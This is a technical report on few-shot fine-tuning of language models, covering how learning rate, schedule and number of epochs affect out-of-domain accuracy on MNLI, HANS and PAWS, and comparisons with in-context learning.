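# Few-Shot Fine-Tuning and Out-of-Domain Accuracy: Learning Rate, Epochs and How They Are Chosen

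## What is few-shot fine-tuning, and what counts as out-of-domain?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that adjusts the same weights (the network's internal numbers) on examples of one task. Few-shot fine-tuning uses very few labelled examples, about 2 to 128 in this report. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, used sets of 2, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

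Small training sets are common because labels cost money, and they are risky because many different rules fit them equally well. Schick and Schütze (2020) give a toy example in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. A text that calls a pizza the best the writer ever had is labelled A, and a text that says better sushi is available for half the price is labelled B. A third text, which calls a pizza average and not worth the price, belongs under A if the labels depend on the food, but under B if they depend on whether the text mentions price. Both rules fit the two labelled examples, so a model may learn the wrong one and still do well on more text of the same kind while failing elsewhere. Experiments have given conflicting results on how likely this is and how much the training settings affect it.

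### How a training run changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning works on pairs of an input $x$ and a correct answer $y^*$. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss, which Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the answer's $t$-th token after the input and the answer's earlier tokens. If the answer is a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of that token's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss never reaches zero, so even an example that the model already gets right still changes the weights a little.

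The push comes from the gradient, a list that records, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. One update step moves all the weights against the gradient:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_k)$$

$B$ is the batch size, the number of examples in the step, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. Most runs use AdamW, an optimiser that also divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. The learning rate then roughly sets how far a weight can move in one step, whether its raw gradient is large or small.

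Schick and Schütze used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, as did Mosbach and colleagues. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained all the weights on 5,000 examples instead of a handful, and found the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out in-domain examples) near $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

The learning rate usually changes during a run, following a rule called the schedule. Warm-up raises the rate from near zero over the first steps, while AdamW's running estimates are still based on very few batches. Mosbach and colleagues raised it linearly over the first 10% of steps and then held it constant. O'Neill and colleagues used cosine decay, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve. They also reran one 8-billion-parameter model with a constant rate, training only a small set of added weights. The constant schedule gave slightly lower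 validation loss in all six matched comparisons at $10^{-4}$, while cosine decay gave lower loss in all six at $10^{-3}$. At $3 \times 10^{-3}$ the constant runs became unstable and finished 1.7 to 5.0 nats worse than their own best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from partway through). The same quoted learning rate can therefore give a stable or an unstable run, depending on the schedule.

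An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With $N$ examples and $E$ epochs, the number of update steps is

$$\text{steps} = E \times \lceil N / B \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, since a last, partly filled batch still produces a step. Sixteen examples at batch size 16 make one step per epoch, so 40 epochs make 40 steps. With 128 examples at batch size 32 there are four steps per epoch, and 40 epochs make 160. Mosbach and colleagues trained for 40 epochs at batch size 32 throughout, which means that their 16-example sets fitted inside a single batch and again gave 40 steps, the first four of them warm-up.

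Epochs and steps are easy to confuse, and they come apart badly when the training sets differ in size:

| Training examples | Batch size | Epochs | Update steps | Times each example is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 128 | 32 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 32 | 1 | 157 | 1 |
| 392,702 | 32 | 3 | 36,816 | 3 |

The 5,000-example row is one of the settings in O'Neill and colleagues' sweep. It has almost exactly as many steps as 40 epochs on 128 examples, but the model trains on each example once instead of 40 times. The bottom row is the full training set of MNLI, a large dataset described below. For BERT, a small pretrained model from 2018, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) follows the usual recipe for that dataset, three epochs at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ (the batch size of 32 in the table is only for comparison). Forty epochs on 128 examples takes far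 fewer steps than three epochs on MNLI.

### Patterns and verbalizers

Most of the few-shot experiments concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) must be true given another (the premise). The older way to fine-tune replaces the layer that predicts tokens with a new classifier whose weights start out random, and a dozen examples are not much to train it on. Pattern-based fine-tuning keeps the original layer and rewrites the task as next-token prediction.

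It needs two ingredients. The pattern is a template that turns the pair into text, and the verbalizer links certain words to the labels. Take the premise "Mia likes pie" and the hypothesis "Mia hates pie", a pair from Schick and Schütze. One of the patterns in Mosbach and colleagues' paper would turn it into:

> Mia likes pie. Question: Mia hates pie. Yes or No?

The verbalizer links "Yes" to *entailment* and "No" to *not-entailment*, so the correct next token is "No". Schick and Schütze take the model's raw scores $s$ for the label words alone and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

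$$q(\text{No}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{No}}}}{e^{s_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{s_{\text{No}}}}$$

Suppose the model starts with a score of 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". Then $q(\text{No})$ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training raises the score for "No" to 3, $q(\text{No})$ becomes 0.73 and the loss drops to 0.31. Training does this by changing weights that the model also uses for every other input, so it can make the model's outputs on those inputs worse.

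Schick and Schütze reached 74.7% accuracy with 100 MNLI examples by using patterns, while a conventional classifier on the same base model reached 47.9%. Part of that gap must come from the unlabelled text and the combination of several fine-tuned models that their full method also used. Mosbach and colleagues used neither, and patterns still did better overall in their runs with 16 examples from RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), an older inference dataset with only two labels.

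Few-shot fine-tuning is often compared with three other methods. One is in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user puts worked examples in the prompt before the new item, and the model continues the text. The amount of text the model can process at once limits how many examples fit.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only two thin matrices, whose product $BA$ it adds to $W_0$. *BitFit* (2021) trains only the task's classifier and the model's bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds to its output and make up less than 0.1% of BERT's weights.

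### Three meanings of "out-of-domain"

In-domain accuracy is accuracy on unseen examples from the same source as the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning set defines the domain because nobody can say with confidence what lies outside a large model's pretraining data; *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on text from across the web has blurred that boundary. Papers use "out-of-domain" less consistently, applying the label to three different measurements.

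The Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI) makes it easy to test a model on genres that weren't in its training data. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the corpus, which has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The training data covers five genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. The "matched" test set draws on those five, and the "mismatched" set draws on the other five, which include face-to-face conversation, fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission's report.

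The shift is mild. The best of Williams and colleagues' three baseline models scored 72.3% on matched and 72.1% on mismatched examples. Accuracy didn't drop on the mismatched set when training data was scarce, either. Schick and Schütze's models trained on 100 examples did slightly better on it, with 75.9% against 74.7% on the matched set. Williams and colleagues' best baseline did much worse on image captions, scoring 60.7% on SNLI, an earlier inference dataset built from them.

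**Challenge sets.** Here researchers pick a shortcut, meaning a rule that fits the training examples but is not the task, and write examples on which the shortcut fails. The best known is HANS, from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Consider two of their premises with the same hypothesis:

- "The judge was paid by the actor." Therefore: "The actor paid the judge." (entailment)
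- "The actor was paid by the judge." Therefore: "The actor paid the judge." (not entailment)

The two premises contain the same words, including every word of the hypothesis. A model that answers "Yes" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis gets the top pair right and the bottom pair wrong. Its correct answer on the top pair doesn't show that it ignored who paid whom.

HANS has 30,000 template-built examples, 10,000 for each of three shortcuts. A model using these shortcuts answers "entailment" when the hypothesis is made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap), a contiguous stretch of it ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced"), or a complete grammatical unit within it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept"). The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the examples, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%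 overall while getting every non-entailment example wrong. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training averaged 52% overall but only about 10% on the lexical-overlap pairs where the right answer is non-entailment. Because the overall score can hide such failures, *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) treats accuracy on the non-entailment half as the key figure.

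Results also depend on which shortcut is tested. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) tested GPT-4 with a few MNLI examples in the prompt. The model got over 90% of the non-entailment cases right for lexical overlap but under half for the other two shortcuts. Mosbach and colleagues report HANS results only for the lexical-overlap part.

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the lexical-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, an imbalance that could lead a model to learn the shortcut. They suspect the imbalance comes from how crowdworkers write hypotheses and not from any one genre. If so, the shortcut works on the mismatched set as it does on the matched set, and mismatched accuracy cannot expose it. In few-shot training, a random draw of 128 pairs from the full training set would contain a counterexample only about one time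 in twelve and would average less than one supporting pair. A set that small contains very little direct evidence for or against the shortcut, and much must depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

PAWS is a test like HANS, but for paraphrase instead of inference. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, swapped words to make pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of real questions labelled as duplicates or not, scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS pairs built from it. Labelling every pair a paraphrase would have scored about 30%. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised accuracy on PAWS to 85%, so the model could learn the distinction from suitable examples. These PAWS pairs come from the same website as the training questions, so "domain" here does not refer to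 subject matter.

Genre tests and challenge sets are both cases of covariate shift, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines as a change in the inputs, $p(x)$, while the correct label for any given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Because the task is constant, "out-of-domain accuracy" from here on means accuracy on either. Current papers mix the two freely. For example, *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) trains on MNLI and counts both HANS and SNLI as out-of-domain. But a score on one is poor evidence about the other. In *In-Context Learning Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Fine-Tuning*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) report that extra epochs lowered out-of-domain accuracy, but they measured it on MNLI-mismatched, a genre test, whereas Mosbach and colleagues used HANS and PAWS, which are challenge sets.

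**Earlier abilities.** Fine-tuning on inference pairs might also leave a model worse at different tasks, such as arithmetic or writing code. This report calls keeping those abilities retention and losing them forgetting. To guard against forgetting when training on few examples, Schick and Schütze added a small amount of ordinary language-model training to the loss. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting on general pretraining text but calls that text "in-distribution", the reverse of the usage here.

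There is no standard measure of retention either. Joshi and colleagues average accuracy over nine categories, including code, mathematics, general knowledge and the refusal of harmful requests, and subtract the original model's average. *InstructReplay* (2026) uses five benchmarks and averages only the declines:

$$F = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \max(0,\; G_k^0 - G_k)$$

where $G_k^0$ and $G_k$ are the scores on benchmark $k$ before and after. A model that loses ten points in mathematics and gains ten in following instructions, with the other three scores unchanged, has forgotten two points by this formula. By a plain average over the same five benchmarks it has forgotten nothing.

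## What have few-shot experiments found?

Pattern-based fine-tuning allows a before-and-after test because a pretrained model can fill in "Yes" or "No" before it trains on any examples. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) ran this test on RoBERTa-large, a model of about 350 million parameters pretrained to guess blanked-out words. They trained it on 16 to 512 examples per label, or 48 to 1,536 total for MNLI's three labels. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ and the batch size 8. They drew five training sets of each size and took the median score.

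The table gives their scores before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, and after fine-tuning with a penalty described below. SNLI's challenge set is the Scramble Test, which pairs sentences such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The QQP and PAWS scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The rest are accuracies.

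| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| MNLI | HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| QQP | QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| QQP | PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| SNLI | Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

Every in-domain score rose by more than 30 points, but every challenge-set score fell, and the drops grew with the amount of training data. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, accuracy eventually fell below 10% on the non-entailment pairs and reached 100% on the entailment pairs. Three other patterns gave similar results, and HANS accuracy fell from about 62% to between 53% and 56%.

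Utama and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pretraining. Their accuracies are also consistent with a milder explanation, that fine-tuning made "Yes" more likely for both entailment and non-entailment pairs. If "Yes" becomes the model's answer to both, accuracy falls to 50%, even if the model still finds "Yes" less likely for the non-entailment pairs and so can tell the two apart.

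### Protecting what the model already knew

The penalty in the last column discourages the weights from moving far from their pretrained values $\theta^{0}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta^{0}_i)^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$, which Utama and colleagues set to 5,000, controls the strength of the pull. The mixing weight $\alpha$ rises along an S-shaped curve, so the penalty is strongest early in the run and then fades. With their settings, $\alpha$ would rise from 0.002 to 0.98 over a run of 1,000 steps.

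The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. On PAWS and the Scramble Test, it recovered only about a third of the loss. The benefit was largest at around 32 examples per label, in the middle of the range. Freezing the lower 18 of the model's 24 layers preserved HANS accuracy slightly better (61.6%), but MNLI accuracy reached only 76.5%, and Scramble Test accuracy fell to 45.3%, lower than with neither the penalty nor freezing.

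In a more recent before-and-after comparison, *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found bigger losses and a different remedy. They started with a multilingual version of BERT that they had already fine-tuned on OLID, an English dataset of offensive posts. Its macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) on OLID's test set was 0.795. They then trained it further on 500 examples from a second dataset, MLMA, in one language at a time. The mean OLID score fell to 0.655 after the Arabic examples, 0.530 after the French and 0.435 after the English. The three English runs varied widely, ending at 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248.

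Some of that loss comes from the labels rather than the small number of examples. MLMA counts indirect discriminatory remarks as offensive, and 88% of its English examples are labeled offensive, while OLID concentrates on open insults. A model that learns MLMA's definition will mislabel some OLID posts for that reason alone. This is harder than covariate shift, where the correct label for a given post stays the same.

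Ren and colleagues reduced the loss with replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. They trained on about 6,500 MLMA examples in all three languages and added OLID examples equal to 30% of that number. The OLID score fell only to 0.754. This run used thirteen times as much new data as the few-shot runs, yet the score fell far less, so the amount of new data cannot by itself explain the drop.

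### More data and larger models

RoBERTa-large also does much better on HANS when it trains on all of MNLI. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned several models on all 392,702 examples, using an ordinary classifier and a batch size of 32. The table shows each model's accuracy after one epoch and then after six, as the median of six runs at learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The last three columns cover the lexical-overlap part of HANS, and the last of these averages that part's two halves.

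| Model | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong | HANS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 59.4 → 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 54.6 → 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 90.6 → 96.0 |

Longer training raised all four models' accuracy on the pairs that defeat the shortcut, while in-domain accuracy, measured on MNLI, changed by at most 1.5 points. Gains on these pairs can be misleading on their own, however. BERT-base gained 40 points on them but lost 35 on the other half, and its average stayed close to chance. It mostly predicted "Yes" less often, whereas the two RoBERTa models learned to tell the pairs apart.

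The gains were smaller for paraphrase. RoBERTa-large, trained on QQP, rose from 19.0% to 23.9% on the PAWS pairs where the shortcut fails, and ELECTRA-large, another pretrained model, rose from 23.9% to 42.0%.

These results and those of Utama and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. RoBERTa-large correctly classified under 10% of the shortcut-defying pairs after training on 1,536 examples, and 81.4% after one pass through the full dataset. The two teams used different output layers, which may explain some of the gap, but accuracy on these pairs seems to fall and then recover as the training set grows. A likely reason is that the full dataset contains 261 lexical-overlap counterexamples, which the model trains on six times over six epochs. A small sample may contain none, and training for more epochs can't add any.

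The comparison between one epoch and six also mixes two changes, longer training and a lower learning rate. Bandel and colleagues reduced the learning rate linearly over the six-epoch run, so it was still about 89% of its peak at the one-epoch checkpoint but zero by the sixth epoch. Some of the improvement could come from that decay. One epoch was also 12,272 update steps, far more than in any of the few-shot runs described here.

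Mosbach and colleagues tested how much the results depend on model size. They fine-tuned seven of Meta's OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and all pretrained on the same data. For each model size and dataset, they drew ten training sets of 16 examples, and repeated the experiment with sets of up to 128 examples.

In the smallest models, more training data raised in-domain accuracy but left HANS accuracy low, as Utama and colleagues found with RoBERTa-large. In the larger models, HANS accuracy rose with the number of examples. When trained on RTE, even the 1.3-billion-parameter model did well on both RTE and HANS in some runs, and many of the larger models scored higher on HANS than on RTE. Training with LoRA gave very similar results to training all the weights. The paraphrase runs are weak evidence either way, because only 10 of the 70 models trained on QQP scored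 higher than always giving the more common answer would.

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2021 result to RoBERTa-large's size. Their results for small models fit this explanation, but RoBERTa-large also differs from OPT in its architecture and pretraining data. RoBERTa-large reached 92.4% after six epochs on the full MNLI dataset, which shows that a model of 350 million parameters can learn to resist the shortcut. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to do so.

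### Fine-tuning compared with in-context learning

In-context learning changes no weights, so it cannot cause forgetting, which makes it a natural baseline for fine-tuning. Several early comparisons found it more robust than fine-tuning, but many of them used GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, for in-context learning and a model hundreds of times smaller for fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues compared the two methods on the same models with the same number of examples. The table shows how many points higher fine-tuning scored than in-context learning on HANS with 16 examples, using the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy.

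| OPT model | Trained on RTE | Trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0 | 0 |
| 350M | +1 | 0 |
| 1.3B | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7B | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| 13B | +11 | +8 |
| 30B | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning clearly outperforms in-context learning at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models score near 50% with both methods, so their ties mean little. At 30 billion, fine-tuning loses its advantage because in-context learning starts to work, averaging 60.5% on HANS with RTE examples, up from about 50% in the small models. If checkpoints are chosen by their HANS score instead, fine-tuning is ahead at 30 billion too. In the same experiment on RTE with Pythia, another family of open models, fine-tuning was ahead by 2 to 8 points at four of five sizes and tied at the other.

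None of these averages is high. The 60.5% figure implies that the fine-tuned 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models averaged about 62% to 64% on HANS after training on RTE. Some runs did much better, but a typical run with 16 examples still misclassified a large share of the pairs.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on artificial languages, where they could control exactly how far the test data lay from the training data. They wrote grammars that generate strings of digits or other symbols. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 1 and 1,024 strings to learn from, then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones made by adding, deleting or replacing a single token. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a random valid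 string gets a lower loss than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy on HANS, AUC does not change when a model only becomes more biased towards one answer.

All the fine-tuned models scored above 0.99 on the grammar they were trained on when they had enough strings, such as 512. In-context learning with up to 32 strings scored from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. To test generalisation, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the grammar's rules. Fine-tuning lost its large advantage on these changed grammars, where the two methods did about equally well and both coped only with the grammar that had a single changed rule.

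Ghosh and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on MNLI, and fine-tuning generalised better out-of-domain, in agreement with Mosbach and colleagues. This is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. Ghosh and colleagues trust this result less than their results on artificial languages, because they found signs that MNLI was in some models' pretraining data. They also point out that some of the studies in which in-context learning did better had fine-tuned for one to five epochs, which may have been too few.

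By contrast, results from a stronger model tend to favor putting examples in the prompt over fine-tuning on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. In one experiment, the training set was 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence stating that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the matching name from four options. With the whole training set in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, scoring far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

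The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected structure of 110 invented categories. Fine-tuning alone then got some reversed facts right, though in-context learning still did better. These experiments test whether models can draw new conclusions from facts, which is a different problem from labelling sentence pairs. The training sets were also mostly large, and the usual learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$, 30 times the rate in the OPT experiments. Lampinen and colleagues don't report whether a lower rate would have narrowed the gap.

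One of their experiments was few-shot. They invented a procedure resembling differentiation, in which $\sin$ becomes "meep", $b^x$ becomes $x^b$, and products have their own rule. The correct answer for $35^x \cdot \sin(x)$ is $\sin(x) \cdot 35^x + x^{35} \cdot \text{meep}(x)$. They fine-tuned the model on sets of various sizes, including 4 and 8 examples, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and tested it on combinations of functions it had not seen together. They scored its output against the correct answer using a text-overlap measure.

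Lampinen and colleagues found that in-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning when examples were few, and that fine-tuning improved as their number grew. With few examples, fine-tuning was worse at learning the procedure at all, but moving out-of-domain brought no extra penalty, since the models did about as well on new combinations as on fresh examples of familiar ones. The evidence is thin, because the researchers fine-tuned on only three training sets of each size and call the results preliminary.

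Fine-tuning also improved when researchers added to the training data. For the celebrity and category facts, they prompted a model to write out conclusions that followed from the training set, then trained on those too. In many cases, this outperformed in-context learning. For the invented procedure, they put a short note before each answer naming the types of function involved, which helped with 8 examples and less with 4. Putting the note after the answer did not produce the same gain, which suggests that the note worked as a reasoning step at test time and did little to improve what the model had learned in its weights.

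Model quality may explain part of the disagreement over which method generalises better. In-context learning barely worked in small OPT models but matched fine-tuning at 30 billion parameters. It usually did better than fine-tuning in Gemini 1.5 Flash, but did worse on some tests in the smaller Flash-8B. Size isn't the only factor, since Ghosh and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned better in context than the 12-billion-parameter one.

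### The evidence on epochs

Few of these experiments varied the number of epochs while holding the training set fixed. Utama and colleagues did so twice, training on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 epochs and on 512 per label for 1 to 9. Both times, accuracy on HANS's non-entailment pairs dropped immediately and then stayed roughly flat. They concluded that the number of examples, not the number of training steps, makes the model adopt the shortcut.

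At a batch size of 8, ten epochs on 96 examples is 120 steps, and one epoch on 1,536 examples is 192. Out-of-domain accuracy had already dropped by step 120, so the curves show only that training for longer didn't make it much worse or better. They can't show how the drop developed over the first hundred steps. All the runs also used the same learning rate, and a smaller one might have produced a slower or smaller drop.

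Mosbach and colleagues plotted HANS accuracy at each step for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on three different sets of 128 examples. (Their text gives the training data as MNLI, the figure's caption as RTE.) They noticed that accuracy in some runs changed dramatically after about 75 steps, which is around epoch 19 of 40 at four steps per epoch. Their 16-example runs were too short to reach that point. They leave the cause to future work, and three runs are too few to show how often such changes happen or what share is due to the particular examples drawn.

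Duan and colleagues state most plainly that extra epochs hurt. They fine-tuned the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, on 20 MNLI examples, trying learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$ and between 2 and 100 epochs. They report that out-of-domain accuracy declined as the number of epochs increased, but they give no accuracies for different numbers of epochs. All six of their figures plot results against the number of worked examples in the prompt. A reader therefore can't tell how large the decline was, when it began, or whether it appeared at every learning rate.

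Their choice of settings is also hard to reconcile with a steady decline. They selected the learning rate and number of epochs that gave the highest out-of-domain accuracy, and the experiments they report use a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 40 epochs, the same as Mosbach and colleagues. If every additional epoch had hurt, the best number of epochs should have been close to 2. So at that learning rate, any harm probably began after epoch 40, unless they carried the settings over from the earlier paper.

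The measurements are too noisy to support a firm conclusion. Duan and colleagues calculated each accuracy from 100 test items, which gives a standard error of about 5 points when the true accuracy is near 50%. They found deviations of about 15% when they varied the number of test items. They judged these minimal and fixed the random seed from then on. Fine-tuning scored between 40% and 50% on MNLI-mismatched with two labels, where guessing would score about 50%.

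With four worked examples in the prompt, their 125-million-parameter model reaches about 90% on MNLI-matched, but in-context learning stays between 40% and 50% on the mismatched set. Other models have scored almost the same on the two sets. In experiments by Mosbach and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model averaged only 71.4% in context on the two-label MNLI task. An evaluation error seems more likely than a real gap of 40 points.

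Duan and colleagues mainly wanted to test context distillation. The teacher, OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, has worked examples in its prompt, and the 125-million-parameter student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities without those examples in its own prompt. Half of the student's loss measures its distance from the teacher, and half is the cross-entropy on the correct labels. The student scored 60% to 65% on MNLI-mismatched, better than plain fine-tuning, though the doubts about noise apply to this result too.

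Newer work adds only indirect evidence about the number of epochs. Ghosh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and kept the best epoch of each run. The median best epoch was 7.5 for the Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3, even though Llama-3 trained at ten times the learning rate. A number of epochs that suits one model family may therefore be badly wrong for another. These figures are based on scores on the trained grammar, so they don't show which epoch was best out-of-domain. Lampinen and colleagues and Ren and colleagues did not set out to compare numbers of epochs.

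None of these three teams repeated the 2021 test on a recent model by training it on a few dozen sentence pairs and tracking its HANS accuracy from before training began through many epochs. The best published curves of this kind are still those from RoBERTa-large and the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, each at a single learning rate.

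## Why does fitting a few examples change answers on other data?

All inputs share the same weights, so training on a few examples can also change the model's answers on other data and lower out-of-domain accuracy. The examples may be too few to distinguish the right rule from a shortcut, and further training may then strengthen the shortcut. Training with a newly added output layer may damage what the model learned in pretraining. Updates that make one label more likely may also do so on inputs where that label is wrong. Several of these can happen in the same run.

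### Sixteen examples fit many rules

A property unrelated to entailment, such as whether the premise has an even number of words, can match the labels of a few examples by chance. If half of all sentence pairs have the property, it will match the labels of 16 random pairs perfectly, in one direction or the other, about once in 33,000 draws. A large network computes a huge number of properties of its input, and out of 100,000 unrelated ones, about three would match all 16 labels. With 128 examples, essentially none would.

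Shortcuts are harder to rule out because they predict the label most of the time. A property that agrees with the label in 90% of cases has a 19% chance of fitting 16 random examples perfectly, but only about a 1 in 700,000 chance of fitting 128. Lexical overlap is even harder to rule out, since a small random sample of MNLI may contain no pairs that test it.

Even the full MNLI dataset leaves some room for a model to rely on the overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict this shortcut have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those 133 pairs right by learning a second shortcut, that such a negation means contradiction, while keeping the first.

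The rule a model learns depends partly on what it can already compute easily. McCoy and colleagues trained several models on the same MNLI data. SPINN, which combines words into phrases by following the sentence's grammatical tree, did markedly better than two models without such trees on HANS pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise or one of its grammatical units. But having the relevant ability isn't enough. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", although earlier tests had found that it could match verbs with their subjects. McCoy and colleagues attribute this largely to the training data, which contains too few examples where the distinction matters.

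In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on IMDB film reviews and estimated how much each word contributed to the model's predictions. Training on nine reviews raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, but the words most closely tied to negative predictions were common ones with no bearing on sentiment. With about 100 reviews, accuracy reached 85% and the top words included "bad", "not", "no" and "worst". The larger set seems to have led the model to rely less on accidental patterns and more on words relevant to sentiment.

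Models also tend to learn simple patterns first. *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* reports that fine-tuning quickly changes how likely a model is to produce particular topics and styles, while learning facts is slower and takes much more capacity. Newer models still learn shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found language models relying on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 as speculative because the presence of those links in their training data could not be confirmed, and it did not test reasoning models.

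### Training continues after every answer is right

With two label words, the margin $m$ is the score of the right word minus the score of the wrong one. The softmax formula then gives the loss and its slope as

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The slope's size equals one minus the probability of the right answer. Any margin above zero gives a correct answer, so accuracy has nothing left to gain once every training margin is positive. The loss can still fall:

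| Margin | Probability of right answer | Loss | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Suppose a model has learned a shortcut, and the training examples contain nothing else it can use. Each training margin equals the weight the model gives the shortcut. An out-of-domain item contains genuine evidence worth +3 for the right answer, but the shortcut points to the wrong one. When the shortcut's weight is 2, the out-of-domain margin is $3 - 2 = +1$ and the answer is right. After further training raises the weight to 5, the margin is $3 - 5 = -2$ and the answer is wrong. Training accuracy is 100% at both points, and the training loss falls from 0.127 to 0.007.

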